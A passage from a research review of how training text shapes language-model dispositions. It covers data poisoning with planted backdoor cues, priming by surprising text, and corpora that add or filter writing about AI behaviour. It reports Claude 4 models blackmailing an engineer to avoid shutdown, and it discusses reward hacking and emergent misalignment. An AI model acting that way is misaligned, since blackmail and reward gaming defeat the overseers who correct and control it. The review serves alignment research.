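All the language-model experiments used fine-tuning, with several passes over the data, and nearly all changed only a small set of added weights. Pretraining is different because a web corpus already contains plenty of contrast. Souly's planted documents, for instance, sat among millions of ordinary ones in which normal text continued normally. That contrast may be one reason Souly's models linked the gibberish to the cue and wrote coherently otherwise. In *SilentCall*, too, the clean data kept the hidden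 action tied to its cue. This explanation is hard to test in Souly's setting, because nobody could expect a working language model from pretraining on planted documents alone.

### From a cue to a disposition

Unlike a disposition, a backdoor is designed to appear in very few situations. The 250 documents in Souly's study changed what a model did after one cue and left the rest of its behaviour intact. If anything, this is evidence that a few unusual documents can have a large effect without changing a model's general character.

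The planted cue is also unusual because it appears in no other documents. A corpus already contains many texts about machines facing shutdown, and any new ones have to compete with them. Suppose there are 100,000 such stories, and the machine resists in 70,000 of them. Adding 250 stories in which it complies lowers the conditional frequency of resistance from 70% to 69.8%. A model that follows conditional frequency would barely change, although 250 documents were enough to plant a response to the cue.

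Zhang and colleagues planted one behaviour that needed no cue, so any user could have encountered it. They trained models to prefer one product over another, or to state a falsehood such as that California is larger than Texas. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answer when asked about the same comparisons in new words. But a preference between two printers is much narrower than a disposition, and the planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus. That is about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much text as Souly's 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues tested lower shares only for the gibberish behaviour, so there is no evidence that a small, constant number of documents could change a preference for every user.

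Planted behaviours can also generalise to new cues and tasks. Hu and colleagues found that their agent responded to new variants of its cue about as readily as to those in its training data. They leave open whether a behaviour that doesn't reduce to a fixed string could be planted as durably. The misalignment that Clarke and colleagues produced is closer to such a behaviour, since it appeared in free answers to dozens of questions unrelated to the training tasks. It depended on the instruction at the top of the prompt, but not on its exact wording. A similar instruction that the model had never seen, and that didn't mention gaming a test, raised the rate of misaligned answers from 5% to about 10%.

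That is a broad tendency with a loose cue. Resistance to shutdown might work the same way if a model shows it mainly in prompts that read like science fiction. Realistic stories about machines that accept shutdown could then lower the overall frequency of resistance, but the contrast might also teach the model to associate resistance more strongly with the fictional style. A test written in plain business prose would detect the drop in resistance but miss the stronger association.

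## Surprising, emotional and assertive text

Researchers who plant documents in training data usually vary the number of documents. To test for salience, they have to keep that number fixed and change the text's content or style. Surprise is the easiest property to study this way because it can be measured exactly. More recent experiments have tested emotion, moral language and other features of vivid writing.

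### The effect of one odd text

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one odd text at a time and measured how far the effects spread. They used a language model to generate 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The texts for each keyword range from true facts through fantastical stories to words in random order. One text about hurricanes ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

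The researchers inserted each text separately into the fine-tuning or continued pretraining of an existing PaLM 2, Gemma or Llama model. The text was one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After training on the hurricane text, a model also became more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion, although the text mentions none of them. Sun and colleagues call this spillover *priming*, a term from psychology.

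The priming score for a keyword $k$ is

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over } j \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid x_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid x_j)},$$

where the $x_j$ are test prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The memorization score is the same ratio for the text's own opening, $c$:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}.$$

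Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.01% to 2% after the prompt about sand, and from 0.02% to 1% after one about polluted water. The ratios are 200 and 50, and their average, 125, is the priming score over these two prompts. If the word's probability at the end of the hurricane text rises from 0.001% to 50%, the memorization score is 50,000.

Even with a score of 125, this model would call the sand something else 98% of the time. The score also favours rare words. If "purple" went from 5% to 10%, it would score only 2, despite a larger gain in percentage points. Scores are therefore hard to compare across keywords, but texts that share a keyword can be compared because their test prompts and starting probabilities are the same.

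Sun and colleagues took eight measurements before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it, and checked which best predicted priming. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its context. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about 0.001 (a surprisal above about 10 bits) caused priming, while the others caused very little. The pattern held for different keywords and in all three model families.

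The keyword's probability was a better predictor than the loss on the whole text. This may help explain why Paulo and colleagues found that average surprisal hardly predicted which pieces of bad advice had the most influence. In a 100-token passage averaging 2 bits per token, replacing a 2-bit token with a 10-bit one raises the average only to 2.08 bits.

The relationship between surprise and priming held even when the copies were spread out. With the text in only one of every 20 batches, it was clear after three exposures, and it was still there with one exposure every 50 batches. Two texts on different themes, inserted during the same training, each caused about as much priming as they did alone. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs when the word was a colour. When the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, surprise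 predicted priming much less well.

### Is surprise the cause?

The gradient on an improbable token's score levels off well before the token's probability falls to 0.001, so the size of a single training step can't explain why priming starts near that probability. The total change in score might explain it, because a larger change may have more side effects on the model. With only two possible tokens, the gap between their scores has to change by about 2.2 to raise a token from 10% to 50%, and by about 11.5 to raise it from 0.001% to 50%.

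Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea by checking whether priming rose together with memorization over the first five training steps. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they don't have an explanation that covers all three models.

They also considered whether surprise causes the priming, since texts with improbable keywords may be odd in other ways. For each keyword, they took the four texts that had caused the most priming and had a language model rewrite them with "stepping stones", intermediate words that lead up to the keyword. One original text says that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version says that the banana is a bright red-orange, more accurately described as vermilion. The claim is just as false and the keyword is the same, but "vermilion" is no longer very surprising after "red-orange".

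With the new version, the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, although the models still memorized the original text. If the absurdity of the claim had caused the priming, the score should not have fallen, because the new version makes the same claim. The researchers had chosen the most extreme texts, whose scores might have fallen somewhat on any second attempt. But they also tried rearranged paraphrases and texts that spelled out the claim's consequences, and both reduced priming less. This is good evidence that the keyword's improbability matters. However, the score counts only the keyword, so it would miss any priming that had moved to intermediate words such as "red-orange".

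Their other remedy was to leave the text unchanged and, after training, cancel the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters. Median priming fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorization stayed largely intact. Cancelling the largest 4% had only a mild effect. The result shows that a model can learn a text with much less priming, though it doesn't test the effect of surprise.

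### Improbable text and contradicted expectations

Improbability can't be the whole explanation, because words in random order are about as improbable as text gets. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared five false paragraphs with mundane and scrambled versions that contained the same keywords. A model with 8 billion parameters retained the false paragraphs for more than 10,000 training steps after last seeing them. It forgot the mundane and scrambled versions much sooner, and they caused less priming. Five paragraphs are a small sample, but the result suggests that text has the most lasting effect when it makes sense and contradicts something the model has learned.

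A token can be improbable because the model spreads probability over many tokens or because it puts nearly all of it on a different one. Suppose the token that actually follows has a probability of 0.001. In one context the other 999 candidates are equally likely, and in another one of them has a probability of 0.99. The upward push on the observed token's score is 0.999 in both contexts. But in the second, training also pushes the likely token's score down by 0.99, so the gradient across all the scores is about 1.4 times as long, and it acts on a prediction that the model had already learned well.

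Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a confident conflict. Fine-tuning models on mathematics made them worse at other things, but ignoring the tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and uncertainty nearly eliminated this damage. They then tried a gentler method, which gives each token less weight the more certain the model is about what comes next. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three general tests from 81.1 to 76.5. With the weighting, the average fell only to 80.1, and the model did equally well at mathematics.

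A simpler filter that uses only probability gives similar results. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) ignored every token the model gave a probability below 0.4, about 20% to 24% of the total. Ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems reduced its performance on other tasks by an average of 35%, compared with 0.2% when they used the filter.

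Both experiments show that a minority of surprising tokens can cause most of the side effects of fine-tuning, though they measured lost abilities rather than new dispositions.

Training can have large side effects without producing a firm belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model believe 24 false claims, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim. The model usually maintained plausible falsehoods, such as a golfer's decision to turn down a new league, when another model cross-examined it. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were less robust. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By analogy, a story that contradicts everything a model has learned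 about machines might strongly affect some answers and leave others unchanged, without creating a stable disposition.

### Ten ways to write about an animal

Surprise is only one part of vividness. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested ten features of writing in passages about animals on farms, in laboratories and elsewhere. They assembled 1,000 pairs of passages, 100 for each feature, and each passage is about 140 characters long. The two passages in a pair share a topic, but only one has the feature. For example, an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft is "trembling" and "frightened" in one version and "motionless" in the other.

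For each feature, the researchers trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated this with five random seeds on two base models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

The stance test has 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer sides with the animals, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two share nearly all their vocabulary about animals, so a model can't favour one just because it has learned the words. The score is the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it.

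| Feature | Llama, 1B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present instead of distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
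| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

These differences are per token, so they add up over an answer. If both answers are 20 tokens long, a difference of 0.192 multiplies the pro-animal answer's probability relative to the other's by about 47.

Most of the positive effects were much weaker in the larger model. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 short passages are barely enough to change a model of that size.

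Before any training, both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions, with average scores of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Most of the training sets lowered Llama's score. Passages with confident claims reduced it to 0.688 and passages with tentative ones to 0.496, so confident language preserved more of the model's existing stance. Of the seven features with a positive effect, only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised Llama above its starting score. Mistral mostly stayed at or slightly above its starting score.

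Brazilek and Dunn conclude that writers who want to influence a model should assert a position instead of describing a scene. The result for moral vocabulary fits this advice, but the paired passages differ in content as well as style. One says there is a moral duty to rescue trapped animals, and the other says there is a protocol for extracting them. Because the first passage states a moral position, a model that learns a stance from it is learning its content.

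It is harder to explain why the certainty passages would change a model's views on animal welfare, because they don't have to take a moral position. In one pair, sensors have either "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is in the shaft or suggested that one may be. The test may be part of the reason. Brazilek and Dunn note that the pro-animal answers tend to be more declarative and the others more concessive, so a model that had learned to write confident sentences could favour the pro-animal answers because of their grammar.

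The certainty and hedging rows also test almost the same contrast in opposite directions, so their effects should be nearly equal and opposite. They roughly are in Llama, but in Mistral the effect of hedging is about seven times as large as that of certainty. The choice of passages probably matters a good deal, but we can't tell how much from the five seeds because every run for a condition used the same 100 passages.

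### Concrete detail, prediction and stance

The negative result for concrete detail seems to contradict the Wikipedia study by Brazilek and colleagues, in which the most influential edits contained specific commitments, dates and names. One passage, which ranked in the top ten in four of five training runs, described a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's complaint about slow progress.

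The word "concrete" covers two kinds of detail here. In the Wikipedia edits, it means specific facts, such as a named company making a particular promise by a particular year. In the matched passages, it means sensory details, such as a crew member who "felt the cold steel" of a panel and heard claws scraping on metal. An edit can contain many specific facts without any sensory detail.

The two studies also measured different things. The Wikipedia study measured prediction, which can improve without any change in stance. Suppose a model gives a favourable answer a log-probability of −40 and an unfavourable one −41. Training on an article about eggs makes words like "cage-free" and "supplier" more likely wherever they appear, so the two answers rise to −32 and −33. The model now predicts both much better, but its preference for the favourable answer, measured as the difference between the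 two, is still 1. Another text might move the answers to −39.5 and −41.5, which would double the preference but leave the average log-probability unchanged.

Brazilek and Dunn had this problem in their own data. They had first measured how well the trained models predicted questions about animal welfare, and found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. But the passages with these features also contained more words about animal welfare than the passages they were paired with. When Brazilek and Dunn wrote new pairs that shared most of those words, the effects nearly vanished. They had also tried MAGIC, the attribution method from the Wikipedia study. Its estimates shrank towards zero as they added pairs, and some of the largest changed sign, probably because two passages that differ in only one feature have almost the same gradient.

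So the studies are compatible. Specific facts help a model predict text on the same subject, and some evidence suggests that sensory description slightly weakens the model's stance. Neither study tested whether a dated commitment changes what a model recommends.

### Reactions and the beliefs behind them

Training text can also convey an attitude without stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, what they notice and whether they try.

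The researchers had a language model write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who holds one of the three opposite beliefs. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 343 reactions per belief. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each question has six possible replies, one for each belief. They analyzed only kinds of question that were not in the training, such as how the person would cope or why the event had happened.

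Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

Training affected which specific belief a model chose, not only whether its replies were positive or negative. Across the ten models, the trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the replies with the same emotional sign. If training had changed only the tone, a model trained on "incapable" should have chosen all three negative beliefs equally often, giving each a third of its negative replies. "Unlovable" was an exception, since training on it raised "worthless" more than "unlovable" itself. In a statistical model of the changes, the effect of the specific belief was about twice that of positive or negative tone.

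Shared wording explained little of the shift. Wu and colleagues divided the questions into three groups by how closely the matching reply resembled the training text. Choices shifted by 15 points even in the group with the least resemblance. The effect of the trained belief also remained after they controlled for similarity in meaning, and training on neutral replies to the same events didn't reproduce it.

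The sentences that revealed the belief most clearly were also the most emotionally intense, so the researchers made two sets of sentences with matched intensity, one in which the belief was easy to infer and one in which it was hard. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the easy set produced a shift of 20.6 points on kinds of question the model wasn't trained on, and the hard set produced a shift of 17.8, so explicit statements were not necessary. Because the comparison holds intensity constant, it can't show whether more emotional sentences have a larger effect.

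How the researchers presented the sentences made a clearer difference. These are the shifts in the same Llama model after training on identical reactions in four formats:

| Format | Shift, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 |
| The model's own written record of its thoughts | 13.8 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 |

The order was the same in two other models. Neither the number of sentences nor their emotional content can explain it. Grammatical person cannot explain it either, since the first-person record had less effect than the report about someone else. Brazilek and Dunn also found no effect of first-person writing in their passages. The effect seems to depend on whether the model learns to produce the reaction as its own reply. This would be a reason to expect any one story in pretraining data to have less effect,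 because nearly all fiction describes someone else. But the worksheet still produced about half of the full shift.

Frequency also had an effect. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions with neutral ones, the shift towards the trained belief became less specific as that belief's share of the data fell. Replacing them with reactions from a competing belief weakened the shift more, as one would expect if conditional frequency mattered, because only competing reactions change the balance between the beliefs.

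The training also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Models trained on "incapable" gave the option "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained on "capable" did, on factual questions that both could answer correctly (9.8% against 3.1% in one Llama run). The phrase "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 training reactions for "incapable", so the models were probably not just repeating it. Models trained on "worthless" were less likely than those trained on "worthy" to state a need of their own.

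This comes closer to a disposition than priming does, because the behaviour appears in tasks unlike the training examples. It is less clear that the model applies a belief to each situation. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after the instruction "Say something", the shift in the Llama model fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same sign. Much of the change was therefore that the model had become generally more likely to produce sentences of a certain kind. The shift also fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the models had no assigned role or played an ordinary assistant.

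### Which kinds of vividness have support

The evidence is strongest for surprise because of the stepping-stone experiment, but it covers only single words that appear in the wrong place. The evidence for emotion and drama is weaker. Severe harm is the most convincing of these features because its effect was about the same size in both of Brazilek and Dunn's models. Narrative structure and emotion words had much smaller effects in the larger model than in the smaller one, and the result for emotion words could be chance. Sensory detail had the opposite effect.

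In the results for moral vocabulary and for first-person reactions, the text expressed an attitude, openly or by implication, and the model adopted it. This suggests that the attitude mattered rather than the vividness of the text. A flat technical memo could express an attitude too. If a thriller about a rebellious computer has more effect than a maintenance log, the reason might be that the thriller takes the computer's side, not that it is exciting.

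Nearly all of these experiments used fine-tuning or brief further training on small sets of text. Sun and colleagues' odd text usually made up an eighth of each batch, and even in the test with three exposures it was one text in 160. Brazilek and Dunn trained their models only on their 100 passages, and Wu and colleagues only on their 343 reactions, which the models saw up to eight times. In Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, by contrast, the planted documents were about a billion tokens apart. None of the experiments on vivid writing tested whether a frightening story influences a model more than a dull one when each is a single document among billions.

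## Adding and removing text about how AI systems behave

If a language model learns from its training text how AIs behave, writing about dangerous AI could help make AI dangerous. Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, described this possibility in a blog post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that if a developer trains a model on an essay arguing that powerful AIs will probably have bad goals, and later tells the model that it is an AI, the model is more likely to act as the essay predicts, because the essay is part of what it has learned about AIs. Turner wanted developers to change their training data, and did not ask people to stop writing about the risks.

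The hypothesis lacked direct evidence. Researchers had changed the behaviour of existing models by fine-tuning them on documents about misbehaving AI, but the same documents might have no effect when scattered through pretraining data. Influence estimates had linked science fiction to one instance of a model refusing to be shut down, but those estimates rest on an approximate formula. Turner himself called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's news article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. A direct test would train several models from scratch on text that differed only in what it contained about AI.

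### Four training corpora

Tice and colleagues ran such a test with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the *unfiltered* model on ordinary web text. For the *filtered* model, they removed most text about AI and replaced it with repeats of the remaining text. They trained the *alignment-added* model on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well, and the *misalignment-added* model on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI behaves badly. The synthetic documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens for each of these two models, or about 1% of the data across pretraining and midtraining.

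The test consisted of 4,174 two-choice questions, including the one about designing a successor. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The models wrote the documents as research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries, and included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. Claude wrote the other 1,503 questions from a textbook, and these had no matching documents.

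These are the percentages of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment-added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment-added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions. This is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary web text about AI makes a model more likely to choose badly. However, the filter removed good and neutral portrayals along with bad ones, so the result doesn't show which text was responsible.

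A model that guesses between two options makes a misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is closer to guessing than to a consistent preference for misaligned choices. Favouring whichever option comes first also pulls a score towards 50%, and the unfiltered model did this more than the others. This probably explains only a small part of the difference in scores. On most prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that always picked the first option on a fifth of the questions would pick it about 60% of the time overall. If it otherwise behaved like the filtered model, it would score about 35% on the questions with matching documents, which accounts for 4 of the 14 points between the filtered and unfiltered models.

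All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. The next table shows the results on the questions with matching documents, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Model | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with the system prompt |
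|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment-added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Alignment-added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

After post-training, the models ranked in the same order on the questions without matching documents. The gaps between them narrowed but remained, so identical post-training did not erase what the models had learned earlier. The alignment-added model got slightly worse without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in the post-training data, which were mostly about refusing harmful requests and not about an AI's own conduct.

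They trained each model only once because a full run cost about $35,000, so their error bars show variation across the eight forms of each question but not between training runs. A drop of 36 points is very unlikely to be an accident of one run, but a rise of 6 points could be. The questions are also easy for a capable model. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time under the "helpful, harmless, and honest" instruction and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A low misalignment score therefore shows only that a model predicts good conduct when the right answer is obvious.

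The added documents did not change the models' general character either. On a personality questionnaire, the alignment-added base model gave fewer Machiavellian and psychopathic answers than the unfiltered one, but the two hardly differed on broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences.

### Why adding text did more than removing it

The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, or about 46 billion tokens, while the synthetic documents added only 5 billion tokens to pretraining. Yet on the questions with matching documents, filtering lowered misaligned choices by 14 points and adding the synthetic documents lowered them by 36. If only the share of the data mattered, the filter should have had the larger effect.

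The filter removed nine times as much text as the synthetic documents contain, but the two amounts are not comparable. Tice and colleagues built the filter to miss as little as possible. It removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that mentioned a robot or similar entity together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It caught a news report on military ethics that mentioned a mine-detecting robot, and a podcast transcript that advertised a course on networking. Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most frequent triggers. Little of the removed text shows an AI making a choice, whereas every synthetic document does, so the natural corpus could contain far fewer such scenes than the synthetic documents.

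Conditional frequency might therefore explain the result. Let the ordinary corpus contain $N$ scenes in which an AI faces such a choice, and suppose the AI behaves badly in 45% of them, to match the unfiltered model. After a developer adds $S$ scenes of good behaviour, the frequency of bad behaviour is

$$\frac{0.45N}{N+S}.$$

This equals 9% when $S = 4N$. If the developer adds the same number of scenes of bad behaviour instead, the frequency should become

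$$\frac{0.45N + 4N}{5N} = 89\%.$$

The misalignment-added model scored 51%. So in this simple form, conditional frequency can explain why the good examples worked or why the bad ones had only a weak effect, but not both.

The number of documents per question doesn't explain the difference, because both models had about 2,800. Surprise doesn't explain it either, at least on a crude reading. If the unfiltered model's 45% reflects what it expects an AI to do, a bad choice has about 1.15 bits of surprisal and a good one about 0.86, so the bad examples should have had slightly more effect.

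The scarcity of good examples may be part of the explanation. When Tice and colleagues collected documents to check their filter, they found few examples of AI behaving well in natural text. A model already trained on many stories about rebellious machines may learn little from more of them, while documents about an AI that considers deceiving its developers and decides against it would be new. But scarcity doesn't fully explain the result, because a model at 45% can still get much worse, and it did when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of training.

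The explanation may instead be a quirk of one training run. The misalignment-added model's rate of bad choices fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about misbehaving AI had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up and can't explain the drop. Until someone repeats the run, the finding that bad examples have a weak effect is much less certain than the finding that good examples have a strong one.

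### Dense articles and long stories

The aligned documents might also have worked because they resembled the test. The model also improved on questions without matching documents, which is some evidence against this, but those questions were not very different from the ones with matching documents. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, on overlapping subjects such as deception and power-seeking. In the published examples, the aligned option often has the AI report something to its overseers and accept a disadvantage for doing so. A model could learn to favour that kind of option without acquiring a wider tendency towards aligned behaviour.

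Tice and colleagues tried less similar text in a separate experiment. They started from filtered data and added one of three collections during midtraining, each about 1% to 2% of the total. The first was the synthetic documents from the main experiment. The second contained 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a virtuous AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The third contained 28,872 stories about an admirable entity whose name was a new token. Both collections of fiction did much worse than the synthetic documents. However, when the prompt told the model trained on the third collection to be that entity, it chose badly less often than the unfiltered model.

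The long stories had less effect than dense, article-like text, which is evidence against vividness mattering. But the collections also differed in other ways. The rewritten stories average about 170,000 tokens and the synthetic documents about 740, so half a billion tokens of synthetic documents contain almost 700,000 examples. Much of a novel is about scenery and characters other than the AI. The fiction was also mostly set in low-stakes situations, and Tice and colleagues suggest that their small models may have been unable to apply its lessons to the high-stakes situations in the test. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of resemblance to the test from the effect of the number of examples.

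A further comparison tested whether filtering helps once the good examples are in place. On the questions with matching documents, the alignment-added model made misaligned choices 4% of the time with filtering and 9% without it. After post-training with no system prompt, the rates were 16% with filtering and 13% without it, so filtering no longer helped. The small effect before post-training fits conditional frequency. In the calculation above, four fifths of the relevant scenes are synthetic and show good behaviour, so removing the natural ones could lower the rate by at most 9 points.

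### How bad examples can help

The misalignment-added model scored worst before post-training but better than both the unfiltered and filtered models afterward. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research on toxic language as a possible explanation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum text made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They measured the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100, then tried several ways of reducing it. One of these was steering, which shifts the model's internal state away from a direction that represents toxicity. These are the results on one set of prompts:

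| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32 | 29 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 |
| Training on example conversations | 39 | 38 |

Adding the forum text made the model more toxic without steering but less toxic with it. Strong steering made models trained with and without forum text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between models whose predictions worsened by a similar amount. The model with forum text reached a toxicity of 16 with almost no loss of quality, while the clean model only got down to 20 with a much larger loss. Beyond about 10% forum text, the benefit of steering shrank.

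Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless one. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is half as large. In a tiny artificial model, a concept became less entangled as the amount of data about it grew. In the language models, Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement itself, but a simple classifier could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal state of the model trained on forum text.

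Something similar might have happened with misalignment. A model that has learned a clear concept of an AI that deceives its developers may be easier to train not to do so. If so, the frequency of a behaviour in the data helps determine how well a model represents it, and later training helps determine whether the model displays it. But the analogy is loose, because forum text made up 10% of the data in the best case, against 1% for the documents about misaligned AI, and it barely improved the results of training on example conversations alone. Tice and colleagues also found no such advantage in models that had received the misaligned documents only late in training, and after post-training those models were worse than the unfiltered one.

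### What the added text did not prevent

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining can make good behavior hard to undo. They fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports, which are all known to cause emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned after training on any of the three datasets, and no pretraining corpus consistently prevented this. After training on the financial advice, the alignment-added model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

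*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting a flaw in how the developer measures success. Learning to do this can make a model misaligned in other ways too. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents to believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, hoping to confine the habit to its original tasks. The model held to the belief even in debate, but this did not protect it from the wider misalignment. It was protected when prompts during training presented the hacking as acceptable.

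A small amount of later data can also override documents about good conduct, even if that data contains no harmful advice. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trade routes. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, their largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

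### Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests

Kutasov and colleagues faced the same question in a finished assistant. In one of their tests, Claude has access to a company's email and learns that the company is about to shut it down. It also finds evidence that the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models threatened to expose him.

The researchers considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the behaviour might have carried over from training on other tasks, or safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on expectations it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave Claude tools and let it act alone. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet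 4 also misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the model may have learned to apply its safety training mainly when it was called Claude.

To change the underlying expectations, the researchers had a model write fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on general example conversations. This model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained only on the conversations. Training on a larger collection, which combined stories with articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the collection grew, up to 350 million tokens, though the smaller collections also had a slightly different mix of documents.

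These results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that fiction performed poorly. Anthropic's models were probably more capable, which may have helped them apply a story to a new situation. Anthropic's stories also described the characters' reasons and inner lives in detail, and many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether these features mattered, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

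Another of their experiments isolates the effect of reasons more clearly. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations much like those in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to only 15%. They then generated new transcripts with instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in every transcript in both sets, so the frequency of good behaviour can't explain the difference. The result was similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

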